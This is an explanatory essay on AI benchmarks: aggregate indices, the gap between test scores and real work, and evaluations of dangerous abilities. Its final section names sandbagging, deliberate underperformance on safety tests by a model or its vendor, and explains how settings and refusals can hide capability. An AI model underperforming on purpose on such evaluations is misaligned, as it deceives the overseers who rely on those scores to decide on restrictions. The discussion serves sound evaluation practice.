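A bigger limitation is that most of the tests in the index share the same weaknesses. If nearly all of them have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, averaging their scores doesn't remove that bias. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

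Even tests that imitate office work can rank the same models differently. Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index. But on AA-Briefcase, the Artificial Analysis test of long office tasks, Opus 5.5 leads 1,800 to 1,785 in head-to-head comparisons. On an Elo scale, that lead means its work would win about 52% of the time. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that most users would notice little difference between the two models, but that Fable can handle some difficult projects that earlier models could not.

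### Gains on tests and gains at work

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, GPT-5 already scored about 86% on GPQA Diamond, but no system tested on the index completed more than 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, the best GPQA Diamond scores were about ten points higher, and the best score on the index was more than 16 times as high. Anyone who took GPQA as a measure of working ability in 2025 would have greatly overestimated the models, but dismissing the test scores because the models failed at real projects would have led them to underestimate the next year's progress.

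Mathematics and physics followed a similar course. Scores on FrontierMath rose from about 10% for o3 in April 2025 to 83% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model had also taken 30 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. These results are useful, and nobody could have looked them up in an answer key.

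Studies of people at work also provide some evidence. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks by themselves. A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program for training a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

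The first METR result compares AI with no AI and the second compares two models, so they measure different things. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of task on which models tend to do best. It counted only active human time, so a model wasn't penalized for working alone for longer. Still, the newer model made a practical difference to people doing a real research task.

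These cases fit an explanation from Hong, Burnham and Bye for the slow economic effect of AI. When a model's work meets 65% of the requirements, a person has to find and correct the faults, which can take as long as doing the job. Once a model reliably meets every requirement, people can hand the task over. Test scores may therefore rise for years with little effect on a given job before the effect grows quite suddenly.

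### Tests for dangerous abilities

Some benchmarks measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A low score on these can benefit the vendor because it supports releasing the model with fewer restrictions, so readers have reason to check whether the vendor tried hard enough to get a high score.

The same settings matter in safety tests as in other tests, but the suspicious choices are the ones that lower a model's performance. Low reasoning effort, a short token limit, a basic scaffold or a lack of tools can make a capable model look harmless. In Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch AI, the effect of a low token limit was mistaken for a lack of ability. In a safety test, the same mistake would produce a reassuring result.

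Counting refusals as wrong answers lowered Claude Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score by about 37 points. On a test of dangerous biology, a score calculated this way would mostly measure the safeguards. It would be useful for judging the product on sale, but it wouldn't show what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. To measure that, the evaluator needs a version without them, like the ones CAISI has tested.

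A customer usually wants the model to be right the first time, but an attacker who can see whether an attack has worked may need only one success, so pass@10 can be a better measure of the danger than pass@1. A small test can also miss a real risk, because a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

A company's incentives can conflict. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security and life sciences users, and its launch table showed the model leading on hacking and protein design. A high hacking score is good advertising for such a product, but it is also a reason to restrict who can use it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, whether the model or the company is holding back.

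An evaluator can address much of this by running the test at several levels of effort and publishing all the scores. If scores are still rising at the highest level, the top score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.
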